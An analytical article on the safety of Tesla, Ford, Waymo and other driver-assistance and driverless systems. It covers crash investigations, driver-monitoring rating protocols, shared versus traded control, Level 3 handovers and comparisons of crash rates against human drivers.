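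Teslas have continued to hit emergency vehicles. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* describes a crash in Fairfield, California, on 13 October 2026, in which a Tesla drove through the cones and flares closing a freeway and struck a patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The 22-year-old driver reportedly said he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on. Investigators had not confirmed that the system was active. If it was, the software failed to recognise the closure and the driver monitoring failed to deal with a sleeping driver. One crash can't show whether the recall made such crashes rarer, and the recall concerned Autopilot, a different system.

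NHTSA has two main inquiries into Full Self-Driving itself. The larger covers 3.2 million cars and examines whether the system can detect when glare, fog or dust impairs its cameras and warn the driver in time. NHTSA opened it in 2024 and in March 2026 upgraded it to an engineering analysis, the last stage before it either closes a case or seeks a recall. Nine crashes, one of them fatal, prompted the upgrade. If the system can't detect the problem, it fails without warning, and in fog the driver may not see the hazard either.

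In July, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information, according to an Electrek report relayed in 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026). NHTSA asked about a 2024 change that turned the poor-visibility alert from red to yellow and removed its sound. Drivers in the takeover experiments responded more slowly to visual-only warnings, so the change could matter a good deal if the driver is supposed to take over when the alert appears. NHTSA also asked about 15 marketing statements by Tesla and Musk.

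The other inquiry began in 2025 and concerns cars that broke traffic laws while driving themselves. AP's *Fed probe suggests Tesla’s self-driving feature wasn’t to blame in crash* (2026) reports 58 incidents, involving more than a dozen crashes and fires and nearly two dozen injuries. A supervising driver may have less time to correct these errors than to avoid a stopped truck, because a car that suddenly runs a red light gives little warning.

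### Why nobody can count the failures

NHTSA has opened nearly 50 special investigations since 2016 into Tesla crashes that may have involved driver assistance, with about two dozen reported deaths, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says*. The NTSB's Ford report shows why such totals can't be used to compare carmakers. Carmakers must tell NHTSA about serious crashes in which a Level 2 system was on shortly beforehand. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 incidents, about 85 per cent of the total. Ford reported 35, and nine carmakers reported fewer than ten each.

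Much of the gap probably comes from how the companies find out about crashes. Tesla learned of 83 per cent of its incidents from data sent by its cars. Ford's cars sent the company data about BlueCruise, but not whether the airbags had gone off. Ford heard about the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when its staff noticed the driver's post on an owners' forum, and about the Philadelphia crash a month later, when the NTSB called. If companies can miss fatal crashes for weeks, they have probably missed many minor ones altogether.

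Even a complete list of crashes would leave out the failures that drivers caught. Ten crashes could be what is left of 1,000 failures after drivers caught 990, which would be a strong argument for keeping a person at the wheel, or they could come from ten failures that nobody caught, which would be a strong argument against it. The crash files would look the same in either case. Crash evidence can show how a driver came to miss a hazard, as the glance data from San Antonio do, but crashes alone can't show what share of failures drivers miss.

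The investigations of the two Ford crashes also recorded how other drivers responded to the same hazards, which usually goes unrecorded. In Philadelphia, another driver swerved around the stopped vehicles, then lost control and hit the barriers. Shortly before the San Antonio crash, a woman in a Chevrolet without cruise control came up behind the same Honda and changed lanes in time. Investigators know about her only because she saw the later crash in her mirror and called 911. If someone using BlueCruise had made the same lane change and nobody had then crashed, no investigator would have heard about it.

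### When the driver overrides the car

In Katy, Texas, on 19 June 2026, the danger came from a person's input, rather than from a failure to step in as in the earlier cases. A Tesla Model 3 using Full Self-Driving on a residential street with a 30 mph limit was approaching a junction where it had to turn right. According to the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the driver overrode the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car went straight on at more than 70 mph and crashed into a house, killing Martha Avila, 76, who was inside.

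The driver had told police that the car was driving itself, and the first reports treated the crash as a possible software failure. Early accounts of such crashes are often wrong. After a fatal Tesla crash near Spring, Texas, in 2021, police believed nobody had been driving, but the NTSB later found that someone had been in the driver's seat. People also misjudge their own driving. The San Antonio driver told Ford he was definitely paying attention to the road, and the Philadelphia driver put her speed at no more than 64 mph. These errors are a good reason to wait for the data in the Fairfield case.

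The Katy findings are preliminary, and Bloomberg News' *NTSB Opens Probe Into Fatal Tesla Crash in Texas* says the final report will take 12 to 24 months. In its July account, the NTSB did not explain why the driver pressed the pedal. If he did it by mistake, "override" is misleading, because he did not decide to take control. The car gave pedal input priority over its own steering and speed control.

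The Katy crash is a real example of the kind of harm that Musk's comparison with an elevator operator allows for. It doesn't show that supervising a car makes people more likely to press the wrong pedal, because drivers also do that in ordinary cars. On 4 December 2026 NHTSA rejected a petition to recall about 2.2 million Teslas over sudden acceleration and said driver error, such as pressing the wrong pedal, was the likely cause, according to Teslarati's *Tesla gets a big win regarding 2.2 million vehicle sudden acceleration recall*. Without Full Self-Driving, a driver who floored the accelerator by mistake might have hit the same house.

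Automation adds one way for a driver to cause a crash. In more than 100 of the 467 Autopilot crashes that NHTSA analysed, the car left the road after the driver had accidentally switched off the automatic steering. Those drivers may not have realised that they had to steer. A clearer signal that automatic steering is off might help them, but it would probably not stop someone who is flooring the accelerator thinking it is the brake.

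To stop a driver from accelerating into a house, the car would have to override the driver's command. Software that has the speed limit and detects a house ahead could ignore a fully pressed accelerator, but it might sometimes override a driver who has a good reason to speed up. Tesla's planned Cybercab has no pedals or steering wheel, so an occupant can't accelerate it into a house but also can't brake if the software misses a stopped truck.

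## Tests of designs meant to keep drivers attentive or give them time

Most cars will keep their pedals for years, and carmakers have tried several ways to help the person using them. A car can check that the driver is watching the road, leave the driver part of the steering, or let the driver look away and give a warning before it needs help. If any of these works well enough, design can make up for human inattention, and Google was too quick to abandon designs that rely on a driver.

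### Checking that the driver is watching

The simplest check is a sensor that measures how hard the driver is twisting the steering wheel. It can miss a hand that rests still on the wheel, which Electronics360 gives as the reason for the many false alarms in the month-long Tesla study. It can also register a weight on the wheel as a hand. IIHS's *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation Test Protocol and Rating Guidelines* (2024) includes a test for this, in which an engineer straps an ankle weight to the wheel and holds a phone-sized block of foam in both hands. Some carmakers use sensors that respond to touch instead, but neither kind detects where the driver is looking.

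A camera can estimate where a driver is looking from the position of the head and eyes. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) distinguishes "owl" movements, in which the driver turns the whole head, from "lizard" movements, in which only the eyes move. A camera that tracks only the head misses lizard movements. Even eye tracking can fail when the phone is nearly in line with the road, as in the Philadelphia crash. Euro NCAP now gives points to cars that detect a phone held high on the wheel or in front of the windscreen, but its windscreen test leaves out the area straight ahead of the driver, where a phone is presumably hardest to tell from the road. Very dark sunglasses can also stop the monitoring from working, and then the car only has to alert the driver to the failure.

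The car also needs a rule for how much looking away is too much. Ford's rule failed in San Antonio because a brief glance at the road restarted its timer. Euro NCAP counts a driver as distracted after a single look away of three to four seconds, or after shorter looks away that add up to ten seconds within a 30-second period. The driver can reset the ten-second total only by looking at the road long enough to take in the situation.

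The second rule might have saved someone in San Antonio. The driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, including four of the last five, so he had spent at least ten seconds looking away by the time he was five seconds from the Honda. A car that added up his glances away could have warned him then, leaving him about two and a half seconds to start braking and still stop in time. But he had probably looked up for up to three seconds after Ford's last warning. If that look lasted two seconds, it would have restarted Euro NCAP's count as well, and he would have had no further warning.

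Both rating bodies also say how quickly a car should respond to a driver who looks away and doesn't look back. The distances in this table are for a car travelling at 70 mph.

| Time since the driver looked away | What the car must do for top marks | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 3–4 seconds | Give a visual warning plus a sound or vibration (Euro NCAP) | 310–410 ft |
| 10 seconds | Alert the driver in two ways, such as light and sound (IIHS) | 1,030 ft |
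| 20 seconds | Add a third kind of alert, such as a tug on the seat belt, or start slowing down (IIHS) | 2,050 ft |
| 35 seconds | Start slowing down if it hasn't already (IIHS) | 3,590 ft |

IIHS also expects the car to call for help, and to keep the automation off until the driver has stopped and restarted the car. This sequence suits a driver who has fallen asleep or collapsed, but it is much less helpful to a driver who looks down just as a stopped truck comes into view.

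When IIHS first applied these standards, it rated 11 of 14 systems poor, two marginal and only one, Lexus's Teammate, acceptable (*First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, 2024). Teammate began its alerts four seconds after the test driver looked away and started to slow the car after 16 seconds. Three systems took no emergency action however long the driver ignored them. IIHS's ratings table still covered only those 14 systems in January 2026, so readers can learn little from it about current software. The Tesla versions it lists, for example, predate the December 2023 recall.

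The ratings can also miss an important fault, a monitoring timer that restarts after a quick glance up. The monitoring tests can't reveal it because the driver looks down continuously, for up to 15 seconds. IIHS published the ratings nine days after the Philadelphia crash, and the two Ford systems, one of them BlueCruise, had the best scores for driver monitoring. BlueCruise's overall rating was poor mainly because of a separate category that covers seat belts and automatic braking.

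Euro NCAP's scoring accounts for the danger of combining a better system with a less attentive driver. Under its *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026), a car gets one score for how well it assists and another for how well it keeps the driver engaged. If the engagement score is lower, only that score counts, so a carmaker that improves the steering but not the monitoring may gain nothing. Euro NCAP's *Kia, Porsche, Renault, and Toyota raise the standard for Assisted Driving systems* (2025) reports that Tesla's Model S got 94 per cent for its emergency backup but 30 per cent for "assistance competence". The low score was partly due to the name Autopilot and partly due to the system resisting the driver's steering and then switching itself off. Volvo's EX30 lost marks because it kept assisting drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings to hold the wheel.

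Driver monitoring now also counts for more in Euro NCAP's main star rating, rising from two points to 25, according to Auto Express. Five stars still don't guarantee good monitoring. Both cars in Euro NCAP's *A new benchmark for vehicle safety* (2026) got five stars, but BMW's iX3 was less sensitive to short glances away than to tiredness, while the Zeekr 7GT got full marks for both drowsiness and acute visual distraction. In November, nine SUVs got five stars, though the best scored only 74 per cent for safe driving, the category that includes monitoring, according to ecomento's *Euro NCAP* (2026).

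All these scores show whether a safeguard works as designed, not whether it makes people watch the road. Drivers in the Tesla field study learned to answer reminders quickly while looking away more. A better test would randomly assign similar drivers to different alert schedules and compare how many in each group catch a failure. The Volvo field study could not separate the effect of new reminders from that of other changes, so there is little reason to think that an alert after ten seconds works better than one after 15, except that it comes sooner.

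Lockouts have a more mixed record than their place in the ratings suggests. In IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving*, around 40 per cent of Autopilot and Super Cruise users said the system had at some point switched off and would not come back on. Some of these shutdowns may have been faults, but if most were lockouts, many regular users have ignored warnings long enough to lose the system. Euro NCAP gives a bonus for locking the driver out after three distractions in half an hour, but the bonus adds nothing to the score of a car that already has full marks for detecting distraction.

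Carmakers have a commercial reason not to be too strict, since drivers can stop using a system that annoys them. According to Electronic Design's *Study Finds Drivers Treat Partially Automated Vehicles as Self-Driving*, the vast majority of drivers who had received reminders found them helpful, though some also found them annoying. Euro NCAP (2026) may withhold points for monitoring that drivers find seriously unacceptable. Safety may not suffer when an annoyed driver goes back to driving by hand. In Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work*, Jessica Jermakian of IIHS said the institute's data show no benefit from combining adaptive cruise control with lane centring.

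### Why Tesla is checking less

Tesla has moved in the opposite direction from the rating bodies. Its cabin camera tracks the driver's eyes, and a driver who looks at a phone for too long gets a warning and eventually a "strike". Five strikes lead to a suspension, according to Electrek. In November 2025, Musk told shareholders that Tesla would review its safety statistics and then, within a month or two, let people text while using Full Self-Driving, according to TeslaMagz's *Musk pushes texting on FSD as software grows*. When an owner asked on 4 December whether the latest version already allowed this, Musk answered, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes", according to EVXL's *Elon Musk Says Tesla FSD Allows Texting While Driving Despite 49-State Ban* (2025).

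Electrek thought the situations in which Tesla allowed texting were probably stop-and-go traffic and red lights. Tesla did not change the driver's duties to reflect this allowance. Fortune (2025) pointed out that the Model Y manual prohibited drivers from using handheld devices with Autopilot features. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Allows Texting While Using FSD In Certain Situations* (2025) carried a warning that not nagging drivers for texting in a traffic jam implies that it is safe. That is plausible, because drivers judge a system's abilities partly by what it lets them do.

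It can be reasonable to adjust the checks to the traffic. During a two-second look at a phone, a car travels about 30 feet at 10 mph and 205 feet at 70 mph. When the driver is using assistance, Euro NCAP also lets carmakers delay the warning for a long look away from 3 seconds to as much as 4.5, as long as the normal limit applies in at least one kind of demanding situation. And strict monitoring could backfire if drivers turn the automation off so that they can text while steering by hand. But few people can read and answer a message in 4.5 seconds, and the argument about slow traffic doesn't support Tesla's November 2026 software change, which relaxed monitoring in the settings for faster driving.

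Tesla's *Article 39* requests exemptions from the UN rules for such systems in Europe. Tesla wants to stop asking drivers to put their hands on the wheel when the camera can watch them, which would at least replace a poor measure of attention with a better one. It also wants the car to be allowed to begin a manoeuvre whatever state the driver is in, even during a warning. This is harder to justify, because the car could start changing lanes just after detecting that the driver it relies on as a fallback was looking elsewhere. In *“Wide differences” in safety of driver assistance systems says Euro NCAP*, the European Transport Safety Council had objected to hands-off driving and car-initiated lane changes at Level 2, arguing that they blur who is in control.

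### Keeping the driver at the wheel

In all of these systems, the car steers while the driver watches. Researchers call this traded control, as opposed to shared control. In one version of shared control, called haptic shared control, a motor applies a gentle force to the steering wheel. The driver can feel the force and either follow or resist it.

*Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) presents a debate about the two designs that three Dutch researchers had held in front of their students over ten years. They started from six problems with automation, including the fading skills that Bainbridge described and the misuse and disuse that Parasuraman and Riley described. One of the three argued that haptic shared control might remedy these problems, because a driver who never stops steering keeps practising and can feel when the car begins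 to steer somewhere odd. Abbink had explained in earlier work that the aim was to keep people involved so that they would catch the automation's errors, not to improve driving performance.

Another of the three replied that traded control was the most promising way to make roads safer. De Winter had written in 2011, with Dimitra Dodou, that shared control performs only slightly better than driving by hand. Traded control, as they define it, also includes automatic emergency braking, which takes over briefly and doesn't need the driver to notice anything. The two sides are partly judging different things. If shared control is meant to catch errors, a trial has to include failures, because how smoothly people drive when nothing goes wrong is a poor test. The virtual-reality experiment by George and colleagues included failures, and its results were encouraging but preliminary. Few other studies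 have compared the two designs directly.

The debate ended in a compromise, with traded control doing better in simple surroundings and shared control in moderately complex ones. The San Antonio case fits this compromise poorly. The interstate was simple until the Honda came into view, so a rule based on the surroundings would have chosen traded control, leaving the car steering and the driver with nothing to do.

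De Winter and colleagues also found less evidence than one might expect that automation erodes people's skills. In a 1958 laboratory experiment, participants learned to keep a model plane level and tried again one or two years later. They did worse than before for the first 15 minutes. People generally retain this kind of skill well, so a driver who has let the car steer for a year may need only a little practice, but they won't have time for it in an emergency.

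Some cars on sale already have a mild form of shared control, which IIHS calls cooperative steering. The driver can move the car to one side of the lane without switching off the lane centring. For IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), researchers showed videos to 1,260 owners who regularly used partial automation. Ford's and Nissan's systems allow cooperative steering, while GM's and Tesla's stop centring the car when the driver steers. When the video showed a trailer weaving in and out of the next lane, owners of the cooperative systems were 48 per cent less likely than the other owners to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. There was no such difference when the video showed an empty road.

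Each group included one hands-free system and one that required hands on the wheel, so the hands-on requirement alone probably doesn't explain the result. Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, suggested that drivers hesitate to steer when they know they will have to keep switching the system back on. Yet most owners in both groups believed their own car would keep helping them steer, so any effect may come more from habit than from knowledge. The owners had also chosen their cars, and the study recorded only what they said they would do. Euro NCAP nonetheless rewards systems that keep helping while the driver steers. Its testers steer around an imaginary pothole at 45 mph, and the car loses points if the driver has to push much harder than usual or if the steering assistance drops out.

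In Toyota's Guardian concept, a person drives while software monitors for danger. Gill Pratt, head of the Toyota Research Institute, presented it in 2019 as a system that would intervene only when it predicted a crash. He compared it to the flight controls of a fighter jet, which carry out the pilot's commands within safe limits. Guardian is therefore closer to emergency braking than to a system in which the driver and the software constantly steer together.

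Guardian relies on software to catch the driver's errors, and software does not get bored. If the driver makes *d* dangerous errors per million miles and the software fails to correct a share *s* of them, *d* × *s* errors remain. This has the same form as *e* × *m*, the rate of software errors that the driver misses, but improving the software no longer gives the driver less to do. Drivers could still become careless if they expected Guardian to rescue them. The software would also need to recognise a stopped car at night at highway speed, which Ford did not expect its emergency braking to do. And Guardian lacks most of what people buy automation for, since they still have to drive.

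### Letting the driver look away

At Level 3, the carmaker stops trying to keep the driver's eyes on the road. Mercedes-Benz began selling its Drive Pilot system in Germany in 2022, and later in California and Nevada. The American version worked only in heavy traffic on approved freeways, at up to 40 mph, in daylight and clear weather. The driver could watch a film but had to stay awake and in the seat. When the system reached its limits, it gave the driver ten seconds to take over. If the driver didn't respond, the car slowed to a stop with its hazard lights on and called for help. Mercedes later raised the system's top speed in Germany to 95 km/h (59 mph).

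In ten seconds, a car covers about 590 feet at 40 mph and 865 feet at 59 mph. Ten seconds is slightly longer than the roughly nine seconds suggested by the takeover studies, and in the later trials near Gothenburg, nobody hit the obstacle when the car had asked them to take over. Some drivers will need longer, however, and safety then depends on how the car stops. In a traffic jam, the cars behind are already moving slowly, but on a fast, open road, a car that stops in its lane becomes the same kind of hazard that the two Fords hit. This is a good reason to begin with traffic jams, but it also makes the product least useful on the long, empty drives where people most want to look away.

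Critics of Level 3 doubt that a driver who responds to a takeover request is ready to drive. Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, imagines a car that approaches roadworks and asks its driver to pause a film. The driver glances up and says, "I'm ready." The driver may understand the scene, or may only have done as they were told. As in the takeover experiments, the first touch of the wheel is weak evidence that the driver is ready. Feng considers whether a car with conversational AI could check the driver's understanding, perhaps by asking which lane is open. But this would take time and attention, and a three-second exchange would use up nearly a third of Drive Pilot's warning.

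A longer warning or a better question helps only if the car detects that it is in trouble. In an invented example, a Level 3 car meets 100 situations per million miles that it can't handle. It detects 99 of them and alerts the driver, and one driver in 80 fails to respond in time. The car deals with the resulting 1.2 or so unanswered requests by stopping. In the remaining situation, the car detects no problem and the driver is watching a film, so there is almost no chance that the driver will notice, whereas at Level 2 there would be some. The maker of a Level 3 car therefore has to make undetected failures nearly as rare as they would need to be in a driverless car.

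Level 3 systems take a lot of engineering but work mainly in traffic jams, and few carmakers have stuck with them. Honda leased 100 cars with a Level 3 system in Japan in 2021. BMW followed Mercedes in 2024, but both have since left the feature out of their updated flagship saloons. Reuters reported in August 2025 that Stellantis, which owns Jeep and Peugeot, had shelved its own system because of high costs and doubts about demand. Other carmakers were still pursuing Level 3. China approved two models, from Changan and BAIC, for limited use in December 2025. GM has announced an eyes-off system for the Cadillac Escalade IQ in 2028, and Ford plans to introduce its first the same year.

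### Averted eyes and wandering minds

A camera can detect a driver looking away from the road much more easily than one whose mind is wandering. The driver states for which Euro NCAP gives points include long and short distraction, phone use, drowsiness, sleep and impairment by alcohol or drugs. None covers a sober, wide-awake driver who is looking ahead and thinking about something else. When IIHS published its ratings, Mueller said that many cars lacked reminders forceful enough to rouse a driver whose mind was wandering. But a car gives even a forceful reminder only when the driver's eyes, head or hands suggest inattention.

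Halin, Devue and Van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *DEV*, accept that a car can only estimate how involved its driver is. One approach they discuss is to check whether the driver is taking in enough information for the situation, whatever else they are doing. A camera might then flag someone who stares straight ahead and never checks a mirror. This would be useful because drivers with a fixed stare were more likely to crash in the Gothenburg trial.

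Their framework would also adjust the automation to the driver. It gives the driver and the car each a shortfall between 0 and 1, the share of the driving that each can't do. If the two add up to more than 1, they can't do the whole job between them. For example, if a car can do 60 per cent of the driving, its shortfall is 0.4, and if a tired driver's is 0.7, the total is 1.1. The car should act before the total exceeds 1, if necessary by stopping safely. Halin and colleagues have not tested this, and nobody yet knows how to measure the two numbers reliably. The sum also assumes that the driver and the car cooperate perfectly, each covering what the other can't do, which isn't the case when the driver expects the car to brake.

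The remedies therefore differ in which lapses they can reach.

| Remedy | Distraction | Over-trust | Complacency | Vigilance decrement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera and escalating alerts | Catches long looks away, and short ones if the car adds them up | Misses a driver who watches but won't act | Catches it only once the eyes stray | Catches drowsiness and closed eyes, but not a blank stare |
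| Shared control | Makes long looks away harder | May help, since the driver is already steering | Gives the driver constant work | Probably helps for the same reason |
| Guardian | Steps in if a distracted driver errs | Could create a new kind, if drivers count on being rescued | Leaves no automated driving to check | Leaves the driver busy, as in an ordinary car |
| Level 3 | Permits it | Leaves silent failures uncaught | Leaves silent failures uncaught | No longer asks the driver to keep watch |

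Over-trust is the hardest of the four to deal with while the car steers. Automatic braking would have protected the drivers near Gothenburg who hit an obstacle they were looking at, whatever they believed the car would do. But each time a car brakes by itself, its driver has a little more reason to expect it to brake the next time.

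## Crash rates with a supervising driver and with no driver

The effect of what drivers expect from their cars should eventually appear in how often the cars crash. A crash rate combines the software's failures, drivers' failures to catch them, and any harm drivers do by stepping in, so nobody has to measure these separately. Comparing the two designs fairly is hard because people use them on different roads, and companies and police count crashes differently.

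### Emergency braking helps, lane centring is unproven

The IIHS and its partner, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), which analyses insurance claims, have studied the same Nissan and BMW models. According to IIHS (2024), HLDI found that 2017–19 Nissan Rogues with collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 8 per cent fewer claims for damage to other vehicles than Rogues without them. Adding adaptive cruise control or ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's Level 2 system, made no further difference. BMWs and Minis with collision warning and emergency braking had 13 per cent fewer of these claims, and those that also had adaptive cruise control had 25 per cent fewer. Adding BMW's Level 2 system made no significant further difference. The cruise control may not explain the larger reduction, because the BMWs that had it also had a better version of emergency braking.

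Insurance claims don't show what kind of road a car was on, so minor crashes in car parks could hide a safety benefit on highways. *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024) therefore used police reports from 17 states and counted only crashes that a Level 2 system could plausibly prevent, where the car hit the vehicle in front or drifted out of its lane. On highways, Rogues with collision warning and emergency braking had about half the rear-end crash rate of Rogues without them (a ratio of 0.51, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.36 to 0.71). Rogues with ProPILOT seemed to have an even lower rate.

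| Rogues with ProPILOT, against Rogues with only the matching crash-avoidance feature | Highways | Roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting the vehicle in front | 26% fewer (0 to 45%) | 43% fewer (20 to 59%) |
| Drifting out of the lane | 25% fewer (0 to 44%) | 31% fewer (7 to 49%) |

A highway system would be unlikely to help most on slow roads, where people seldom use it and its lane centring works only behind another car. Cicchino concluded that something else about these cars or their owners probably explained the difference. Headlights are one possible explanation, because Rogues with ProPILOT were more likely to have good ones and the difference in lane departures was largest after dark.

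Cicchino knew how far each group of cars had driven, but not on which roads. If people who do a lot of highway driving are more likely to buy ProPILOT, they drive a smaller share of their miles on slow roads, which would make the system look better than it is there and worse than it is on highways. The Nissan figures could therefore mask a real benefit on highways.

The BMW result is simpler but not very informative. Cars with Level 2 had 11 per cent fewer lane departures on highways than cars with lane departure prevention alone, with an interval from 32 per cent fewer to 17 per cent more. Nobody knows how often the owners switched the system on. Volvo drivers in an IIHS field test used theirs for between 8 and 20 per cent of their highway miles, depending on the version. If BMW owners used theirs for 15 per cent of their highway miles, a system that halved the risk while it was on would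 cut their total risk by only about 8 per cent, and one that doubled the risk would raise the total by 15 per cent. Both figures fall within the interval, so the study can't distinguish a very good system from a rather dangerous one.

How drivers use the two systems helps explain why emergency braking shows a clear benefit and Level 2 does not. Most drivers leave emergency braking on, it acts only when a crash is close, and it doesn't give them a reason to look away. Drivers have to switch Level 2 on, and GM's Super Cruise was never used on 28 per cent of the cars that had it. Level 2 also has fewer crashes left to prevent. Cicchino put the relevant rear-end and lane-departure crashes on interstates at 6 per cent of all police-reported crashes, and emergency braking, which uses similar sensors, already prevents some of them. Any remaining benefit has to outweigh the extra distraction from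 Level 2.

David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said in 2024 that everything his institute was seeing indicated that partial automation was "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats". Homendy of the NTSB took the same view at the hearing on the Ford crashes, according to an AP story carried by WDBO. In July, Harkey told WTOP (2026) that such systems "can also have a positive safety benefit", though his colleague Jessica Jermakian had said the institute's data showed no such benefit. The cars Cicchino studied date from 2013 to 2019, so newer systems may well be better, or they may hold drivers' attention less well.

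### Tesla's miles between crashes

Tesla's own figures are far more favourable. In the third quarter of 2025, Tesla recorded one crash for every 6.36 million miles driven on Autopilot, and put the US average at one per 702,000 miles. Hareyan, who reported both figures, noted that they make Autopilot look nine times safer than the average driver.

Road type alone could account for much of the gap. Interstates carried 26 per cent of American driving in 2021 but had only 10 per cent of the crashes, according to Cicchino, so their crash rate per mile was about 0.38 times the average. If all of Tesla's Autopilot miles had been on interstates, the comparable figure for other drivers would be about one crash per 1.8 million miles, and Autopilot's advantage would shrink from nine times to about three and a half times.

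Differences in cars and drivers account for some of the rest. The average American car is nearly 13 years old, as Motor1 points out, and most Teslas are much newer and have emergency braking. Electrek adds that Tesla owners tend to have higher incomes, and that higher-income drivers typically crash less. It also reports that Tesla stopped publishing the figures for over a year and edited past data when it resumed.

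Crash rates also depend on which crashes are counted. Tesla's cars send it data automatically, while official statistics depend largely on people calling the police. NHTSA estimates that people don't report 60 per cent of crashes that only damage property and 32 per cent of those that injure someone. This makes other drivers look safer than they are, which works against Tesla. A comparison also needs to use the same severity threshold for both groups. Tesla now compares "major collisions", which it says American drivers have about once every 660,000 miles, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026). In a letter, the Office of Senator Markey questioned whether Tesla's data were rigorous enough to support claims such as "85% less crashes", which relied on the company's revised method.

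Tesla acknowledges that its assumptions could make its US average too high or too low, and says the most direct comparison is between its cars using Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and its cars driven by hand. This comparison removes most of the difference in car age. In the evidence for its European exemption requests, Tesla also separates the results by class of road. It reports 40 to 69 per cent fewer major collisions and 48 to 59 per cent fewer minor ones with the system on, based on nearly two billion miles in 2025.

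If these reductions are real, they are the best evidence for keeping a driver in a car with good software. The driver and software together would be crashing about half as often as the driver alone, despite the inattention researchers have filmed. But owners still decide when to switch the system on, even within one class of road. Suppose 80 per cent of the miles are easy and 20 per cent are four times as risky, and owners use the system on 90 per cent of the easy miles and 40 per cent of the hard ones. The crash rate with the system on would then be 54 per cent lower than with it off, even if the system had no effect. These figures are invented, but the result falls in the middle of Tesla's range. Tesla could test whether the system itself reduces crashes by asking randomly chosen owners to drive by hand on certain days, as the Utah researchers did.

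### Waymo's record against human drivers

Waymo chooses where its cars go, so its customers can't switch the software off when driving gets hard. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), the newest peer-reviewed comparison, is by the company's own researchers and covers 56.7 million driverless miles to January 2025. The cars had significantly fewer crashes with injuries, serious injuries or airbag deployments than human drivers. The largest reduction was at junctions, where crashes with another vehicle that caused any injury were 96 per cent less frequent (87 to 99 per cent). None of the 11 crash types was significantly more frequent.

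Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles, through June 2026. The counts and intervals in this table follow from its published reductions if the human crash rates are treated as exact.

| Crash outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% (77–85%) |
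| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% (85–99%) |

Waymo's researchers calculate the human crash rates from police-reported crashes and miles driven in the same counties, leaving out freeways and vehicles other than passenger cars. They give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. They also raise the human rate for injury crashes to account for the 32 per cent that nobody reports. Without that increase, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74 per cent lower.

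The human crash rates used for comparison count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. A robotaxi fleet's record is like the per-driver rate, because it includes every crash that one of its cars was in. Comparing it with the one-in-200 rate would make the fleet look about twice as dangerous as it is.

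### An outside check

The most thorough check from outside Waymo is the IIHS study *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), which used the crash reports that companies must send to NHTSA and covered about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Until June 2025 companies had to report almost any contact, so the researchers read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They counted doubtful cases as crashes.

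On that basis, Waymo had 64 crashes, or 1.28 per million miles. This rate was 68 per cent lower (60 to 75 per cent) than the 4.06 for human drivers on ordinary streets in the same urban areas. Injury crashes were 81 per cent lower (68 to 89 per cent). Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle twice, a rate 91 per cent below that of human drivers. They were hit from behind 40 per cent less often, though this difference could be due to chance. Their rate of crashes with cyclists was 19 per cent higher than that of human drivers, but it was based on only three crashes, and this difference could also be due to chance.

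These results depend heavily on the researchers' judgement. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 reported crashes on public roads, or 7.4 per million miles, which is nearly twice the human rate for police-reported crashes. The researchers judged 308 of them too minor to count. Waymo's crash rate would match the human rate if they were wrong about 139 of those. That seems unlikely, since many were light contacts with a stationary Waymo, and police were involved in only 16 per cent of the incidents the researchers excluded across all companies.

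The descriptions also come from the companies themselves. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to analyze the same kind of report for every driverless operator. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven of them that way from the company's account. Human readers may do better, but findings about who hit whom deserve more caution than the total number of crashes. The mileage also comes from Waymo, so IIHS's study is an independent analysis of company data.

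The choice of human drivers for comparison matters most in San Francisco. This table gives injury crashes per million miles for human drivers, including Waymo's figures with and without the allowance for unreported crashes.

| City | Waymo's human rate | Without the allowance | IIHS's human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 2.21 | 1.42 |
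| San Francisco | 6.71 | 4.56 | 1.27 |

The two methods agree almost exactly in Phoenix and Los Angeles but differ by a factor of more than three in San Francisco. IIHS compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's cars drove mostly in the dense city itself. Waymo's method is probably fairer there, so IIHS's 35 per cent reduction for all San Francisco crashes is probably too low. But Waymo's 90 per cent reduction for injury crashes in the city depends heavily on which drivers its cars are compared with.

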